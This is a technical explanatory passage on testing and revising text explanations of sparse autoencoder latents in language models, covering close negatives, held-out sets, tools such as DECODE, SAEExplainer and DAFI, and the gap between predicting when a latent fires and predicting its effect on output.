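Some cases remain unclear after these tests. When a label has only three exceptions, a tester can nearly always invent a rule that fits them, such as "repairs, except those with a specialised verb". This rule predicts that the latent will also not fire on "regrouted" and "rewired". If it fires on neither, there is a better label than the original, but if it fires on both, the exceptions still look arbitrary.

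Two apparent meanings can also be one abstract idea, as Templeton and colleagues suspected of tunnels and through-holes. Engine repairs and surgery both restore something to working order. If the latent detects this shared idea, it should also fire on a text about fixing a clock. Puri and colleagues accept a description that lists unrelated meanings, as long as it covers all of them, so the distinction may not matter for predicting activations.

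A label can be accurate even if it includes an arbitrary exception. "Words starting with S, except 'short'" correctly predicts that latent 6510 won't fire on "short". That is enough for someone who only wants to know when the latent fires, but the latent still fails as a detector for every word starting with S. A gap like this would be more serious in a latent meant to detect deception.

### A tool for sorting failures

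*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a visual tool for sorting failures in three stages. The user first compares latents with similar decoder directions to find pairs that divide a concept arbitrarily. The user then judges whether the explanations of the remaining latents fit their activating texts. Finally, for each explanation that doesn't fit, the user decides whether it missed a pattern in the wording, missed one in the context, or had no pattern to find. The tool shows explanations from three language models for each latent, because agreement between them may indicate that an explanation is reliable.

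The first stage can reveal problems that cannot be seen by examining one latent at a time. One expert found a latent that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". A second latent fired only on "state". Each explanation was reasonable by itself, but together the two latents divided the words arbitrarily.

Three experts used the tool on an SAE with 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B. Each made 138 to 168 judgements in about two hours, and a classifier extended these to the remaining latents. In total, 45% to 51% of latents were classified as well explained, 43% to 46% as having no coherent pattern, and less than 1% as arbitrary splits.

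These totals are weak evidence, because the classifier made most of the decisions. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set of 233 latents, using an F1 score averaged over the five categories. The experts' judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. One of the developers labelled the reference set with help from a language model, so it isn't an independent standard. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the tool may need to add a category for polysemantic latents, such as those with two clear meanings.

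The order in which people read the evidence seems to matter. One expert read the explanations before the activating texts and later reversed three judgements. In one case, the expert rejected explanations that mentioned "missing" things after finding few matches, but on a closer reading saw that the texts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". The two experts who read the texts first had no such reversals.

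The tool compares activating texts only with random negatives, and users can't enter their own texts. One expert asked for a way to type in a sentence and see whether the latent fires, which would have let users test close negatives.

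## Revising an explanation and deciding when to accept it

If the checks show that the explanation is at fault, the tester can revise it in a loop. The explainer receives the old explanation with its false alarms and misses and writes a new one, which the tester scores on texts the explainer has not seen. The explainer needs both kinds of error because, if given only false alarms, it can remove them by narrowing the explanation until it covers almost nothing, and if given only misses, it can widen the explanation until it covers everything.

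### Why the loop needs fresh texts

The invented "stop" latent from earlier shows what goes wrong when a tester reuses the same negatives. It fires on "stop" after "don't" (60% of its activating windows) and after "can't" (40%), and its first explanation is "the word stop". Suppose the tester finds 40 close negatives that contain "stop", shows 20 to the explainer and holds back the other 20. The ones the explainer sees are about bus stops, pit stops, full stops and stop signs. These are four explanations it might have at some point in the loop:

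| Explanation | False alarms on the 20 shown | False alarms on the 20 held back | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The word stop" | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| "The word stop, except in bus stop, pit stop, full stop and stop sign" | 0 | 15 | 100% |
| "Stop after don't" | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| "Stop after don't or can't" | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The explanation with the list of exceptions is correct on every text the explainer saw. It is correct on only five of the held-back texts, which are more examples of bus stops and stop signs. It is wrong on "the rain will stop by noon", just as the original explanation was. A tester who rescored it on the first 20 texts would rate it as highly as "stop after don't or can't".

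The tester can reuse the texts shown to the explainer as often as necessary, as long as a final set stays untouched until revision is finished. If the explanation fails on the final set, those texts can join the shown ones, but the next attempt needs a new final set. All windows from one document or template should go into the same set, because otherwise the final set will contain near-copies of texts the explainer has already seen.

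Revising an explanation also makes the old negatives easier to rule out. Once the explanation is "stop after don't or can't", a text about a bus stop tests it hardly better than a random one. The tester should search again for texts that fit the new explanation but don't activate the feature, such as "Don't stop at the first junction", if any exist. The texts held back from the first search are still useful for comparing the old and new explanations on the same examples.

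### Components and trees

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma and colleagues used a structured, component-based format for explanations and a tree-based explainer that refines them over several iterations. They report that both improve explanation quality. They also analysed how the complexity and polysemanticity of latents change across the layers of a language model.

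Splitting an explanation into components can make its errors easier to locate. Suppose the explanation for the earlier latent lists engine repairs and surgery separately. "Engine repairs" covers 70 of 100 activating texts and "surgery" covers another 25, so recall is 95%. The tester then collects 25 close negatives for each component and finds one false alarm for "engine repairs" and 14 for "surgery". Only "surgery" needs revising, perhaps because the latent responds to just one kind of operation. The combined false-alarm rate of 30% would not show which component was at fault.

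A tree search typically keeps several rewrites and develops the promising ones further, so one bad rewrite doesn't spoil all the later ones. But more candidates mean more chances that one will pass by luck. An explanation with a true false-alarm rate of 20% has an 11% chance of producing no false alarms on ten close negatives. If 20 such explanations made independent errors, the chance that at least one would produce no false alarms is about 90%. The final set therefore matters even more when there are many candidates.

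### Training the explainer on activations

*SAEExplainer* moves the feedback into training, so that the explainer learns from many latents at once. Its explainer reads no example texts. It is an instruction-tuned version of the model under study. The researchers insert the latent's decoder direction into its activations at a placeholder word, and it writes an explanation. Training has four steps:

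1. The explainer learns to imitate Neuronpedia's explanations for 10,000 to 40,000 latents, depending on the model and layer.
2. For each of 5,000 to 10,000 other latents, it writes six candidate explanations. Another language model writes four short texts from each candidate. The candidate's score is the highest activation that any of the four texts produces.
3. Training makes the highest-scoring candidate more likely and a weaker one less likely. The weaker one is normally the best of those that score at least 15% lower, so it often sounds plausible.
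4. The improved explainer writes new candidates, and the preference training runs a second time.

For example, after the first step, the explanation of one latent in Llama 3.1 8B was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of ten texts written from it activated the latent strongly. After the first round of preference training, the explanation mentioned shipbuilding, ship classes and their fates, and eight of ten texts activated the latent strongly. After the second round, the explanation also mentioned the Royal Navy and cancelled ships, and all ten texts did.

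This score rewards explanations that produce strong activations but doesn't measure recall. If the ship latent also fires on American warships, the final explanation may be too narrow, and ten texts about the Royal Navy can't reveal that. Because only the best of the four texts counts during training, an explanation can also score well when the other three fail. The paper reports that when the explainer wrote more candidates per latent, its explanations got better at producing activating texts but worse at describing the latent's effect on the model's output. The researchers conclude that maximising activation narrows an explanation's meaning.

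The main test is similar to the training score, but uses a different prompt and 300 new latents per layer. A language model writes ten texts from each explanation, and a text succeeds if it activates the latent above half of the latent's maximum on Neuronpedia. The table gives the percentage of texts that succeeded. The two baselines are Neuronpedia's explanations by GPT-4o-mini, which are its default, and by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

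| Model and layer | Neuronpedia default | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained explainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

The lead over the default explanations is large, but part of it comes from using a better language model, since Claude's explanations also beat the defaults everywhere. The lead over Claude is between 2.7 and 9.3 points. For layer 15 of Llama, the paper gives 95% intervals for the lead over the defaults (20.2 to 28.8 points) and over GPT-5's explanations (2.2 to 9.7 points), but none for the lead over Claude. If that interval were as wide as the one for GPT-5, it would include zero. The GPT-5 score also differs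 between the main results (54.5) and the significance test (52.5), so the lower limit of 2.2 points may be too high.

The paper's automatic tests also include texts meant not to activate the latent. The prompt specifies sentences "completely unrelated" to the explanation, so these texts resemble random negatives, and all the methods do well on them.

The human evaluation used harder negatives. For each of 50 latents, three annotators read an explanation and two texts, one that strongly activated the latent and one that was similar in meaning but had zero activation. The annotators chose the text they thought would activate the latent, without knowing which method had produced the explanation.

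| Explanations from | Average correct out of 50 |
| --- | --- |
| Neuronpedia default | 31.00 |
| Activation Oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) | 31.67 |
| GPT | 37.33 |
| Claude | 40.67 |
| Trained explainer | 43.67 |

Guessing would give about 25 correct answers out of 50. If each explanation either settles the choice correctly or leaves the annotator to guess, the default explanations settled it for about 24% of the latents, Claude's for 63%, and the trained explainer's for 75%. This is good evidence that many default explanations are too vague to separate similar texts. With only 50 latents, the gap of three correct answers between Claude and the trained explainer could be due to chance.

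The task is also more lenient than detection. An annotator can choose correctly because one text fits a broad explanation slightly better, even if the explanation covers both. The active text always came from the strong activations, so the test can't show whether an explanation also fits weak ones.

### An agent that tests triggers and effects

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation (DAFI), an agent that revises its explanations of a latent for up to ten rounds. It separately explains what activates the latent, what the latent does to the model's output, and how the two are connected. Each explanation has its own score, so the agent can revise the one that failed and keep the rest.

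To test the explanation of what activates the latent, a language model writes texts that should activate it and "boundary" texts, which are close in meaning but should not. The input score is the harmonic mean of two shares:

$$S = \frac{2AB}{A + B}$$

$A$ is the share of the intended activating texts on which the latent fires, and $B$ is the share of the boundary texts on which it does not fire. The explanation passes only if both are at least 0.8. If $A$ is 0.9 but $B$ is only 0.6, the score is 0.72 and the explanation fails.

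These boundary texts differ from the close negatives that expose a broad explanation. The explanation predicts that the latent won't fire on a boundary text, so it is a miss if the latent does. False alarms, where the latent doesn't fire on a text that the explanation covers, lower $A$ instead. The explanation "the word stop" could get a low $A$, because the language model would probably write about bus stops as well as "don't stop". But if the model wrote mostly about refusing to stop, $A$ would be high even though the explanation is too broad.

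This also makes one of the agent's repairs questionable. When the latent fires on too many boundary texts, the suggested repair is to add exclusions to the explanation and write harder boundary texts. If the latent really fires on those texts, the explanation needs to be broader, and excluding them would make it worse. Exclusions help if they name texts the latent doesn't fire on, because they make the boundary clearer to the language model. But the boundary texts change along with the explanation, so a higher score may only mean that the new test is easier.

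On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI had an input score of 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for the baseline, the agent from *SAGE* (2025). That agent writes several explanations for a latent, designs experiments to test them and refines them using the resulting activations. DAFI's first explanations, based on Neuronpedia's examples, already beat this baseline with 82.1%, and revision added the other 9.3 points. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, reached 94.0% on 25 latents, but used about 13.3 million tokens per latent, compared with DAFI's 0.76 million.

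DAFI can also work without stored examples. It puts each token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which tokens activate the latent. Explanations that started from this evidence scored 72.7% at first and 88.5% after revision. The method sometimes finds activating tokens that are missing from the stored examples, which could help reveal misses.

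The agent keeps the explanation from the round with the best scores, so the final score is probably somewhat too high. Testing the explanation on new texts, written by a different language model after the last revision, would show by how much.

More revision doesn't always help. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports that human experts scored 58% when they wrote explanations using Neuronpedia, their own test prompts and steering, while an agent scored 82% and Delphi scored 84%. The post treats this as weak evidence that the quality of the latents limits the scores. The experts may also have written good explanations in a style that was harder for the automatic scorer to apply.

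### When to accept a revised explanation

The tester should set three conditions before opening the final set:

- the false-alarm rate on fresh close negatives is below a chosen limit, even at the top of its interval;
- recall is above a chosen limit, on activating texts from the whole range of activations;
- the explanation comes with a statement of the kind of text on which it passed.

Suppose an explanation is accepted only if the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate stays below 10% and the interval for its recall stays above 80%. An explanation with three false alarms on 100 fresh close negatives passes the first condition because the interval ends at 8.5%, but with six it fails because the interval reaches 12.5%. An explanation that covers 92 of 100 activating texts passes the recall condition, since that interval starts at 85%. "Stop after don't" would fail the recall condition. A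 revised explanation should replace the old one only if it also does better on the same texts.

The kind of text matters because two explanations can make the same predictions in one corpus and different ones in another. In their study of reasoning latents, Ma and colleagues say that stock phrases and reasoning often occur together and that they don't treat the two as opposites. In a corpus of worked mathematics problems, "reasoning" and "phrases that introduce a plan" might fit equally well. Their predictions would differ only on texts such as the one about wiping the kitchen table. Likewise, the "living rooms" explanation would pass on English web text and fail on French. The evidence can support the explanation if it is written with its scope, as "mentions of living rooms, tested on English web text".

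The right pair of limits depends on the purpose. DAFI's pass mark of 0.8 lets an explanation be wrong on one in five of the texts a language model writes for it. That may be good enough for a first look at a latent, but not for a claim that a model never represents some concept.

### Predicting activation is different from predicting effects

An explanation that passes these tests predicts when a latent fires, but not how the model's output would change if someone amplified or removed the latent. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why predicting that change needs different evidence.

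One example has only two activations, which are always equal in ordinary text, and an output that depends only on the second. A linear probe on the first activation predicts the output perfectly, so it would also predict that raising that activation by one raises the output by one. But raising the first activation alone has no effect. Ordinary text can't show this because it never separates the two activations.

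Steering and removing latents can create combinations of activations that ordinary texts don't produce. Guo and colleagues prove that if an edit moves the activations in a direction that the observed texts don't cover, the size and even the sign of its effect can't, in general, be determined from observed activations and outputs. This limit applies to correlations, differences between averages and linear probes. It also applies to tests with close negatives, even when the texts are specially written, because these tests only record where the latent fires.

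Researchers who have access to the model can use its gradients instead. For a small edit, the average effect is approximately

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the model's activations on a prompt, $\Delta(H)$ is the edit, and $F$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ measures how sensitive the output is to each activation, and computing it takes one backward pass per prompt.

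Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B by removing single latents. The gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of the cases where it changed, compared with 17% to 35% for linear probes. The probes did poorly partly because they read only the last token, so they predict no change for a latent that fires only on earlier tokens, which the test counts as wrong.

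The two kinds of evidence can also rank latents differently. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", one method based on observed activations ranked a latent first, but removing it barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the latent it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it only illustrates the problem. The gradient approximation also broke down for most of the latents they tested when they steered at five times a latent's maximum activation.

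In DAFI, Liu and colleagues compared the activation and effect explanations of 215 latents for which both had passed. The two explanations had the same core meaning for only 29.3% of the latents. For another 63.7%, the meanings were different but related. For example, one latent fires on text about tourism, and amplifying it promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The remaining 7.0% had no clear connection. One of these latents fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". A language model helped to sort the pairs, and the line between a loose connection and none is partly a matter of judgement. The activation explanation often gives a rough idea of the topic that a latent promotes, but not of the particular words.

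In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights directly to compute which output tokens a latent's decoder direction makes more likely, then selected latents whose top tokens form a coherent group. About a quarter of the latents in the Gemma 2 models qualified, though the share depends on their chosen cut-offs. To check the predictions, they removed 100 selected latents per layer and compared each with another latent that contributed equally strongly at the same position. In 88% to 100% of these pairs, removing the selected latent changed the score of its top token more than removing the other latent did. For such latents, a short list of promoted tokens can serve as a separate explanation of the effect.

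### Long and short explanations

Longer explanations can be more accurate, but they also contain more claims. In *SAEExplainer*, the explanation of the Dart latent also includes the language's core library and the words "async" and "Future". These details help a lot in writing text that activates the latent. But JavaScript also uses "async", so the part about these words, read literally, covers JavaScript code too. Each added part needs its own close negatives. "Code in Dart" is easier to test and remember, even if it leaves something out.

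The gain in accuracy can be worth having. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 activating windows and 9,000 close negatives, and that two explanations both have 95% recall and make no false alarms elsewhere. The short one has a false-alarm rate of 10% on the close negatives, so it produces 950 hits and 900 false alarms, and its precision is 51%. The long one has a rate of 2%, which gives 180 false alarms and a precision of 84%. Whether that difference matters depends on the use:

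| Use | Error that matters most | Suitable explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching thousands of latents for candidates | A relevant latent never comes up | A short one that names the main topic, with its error rates |
| Treating silence as a sign that a concept is absent | False alarms | One with very few false alarms on the same kind of text |
| Treating activation as a sign that a concept is present | Misses | One that covers every meaning, even if it is long |
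| Steering the model | A wrong prediction about the output | A separate explanation of the effect |

The short explanation is good enough for someone searching for candidate latents, because they will read the latent's activating texts next anyway. It would mislead someone far too often if they took the latent's inactivity as evidence that a text lacks what the explanation describes, since the latent is inactive on about half the windows that the explanation covers. A public database could serve both users by showing the short explanation first, with its recall, its false-alarm rate on close negatives and the kind of text tested, and the longer explanation underneath.
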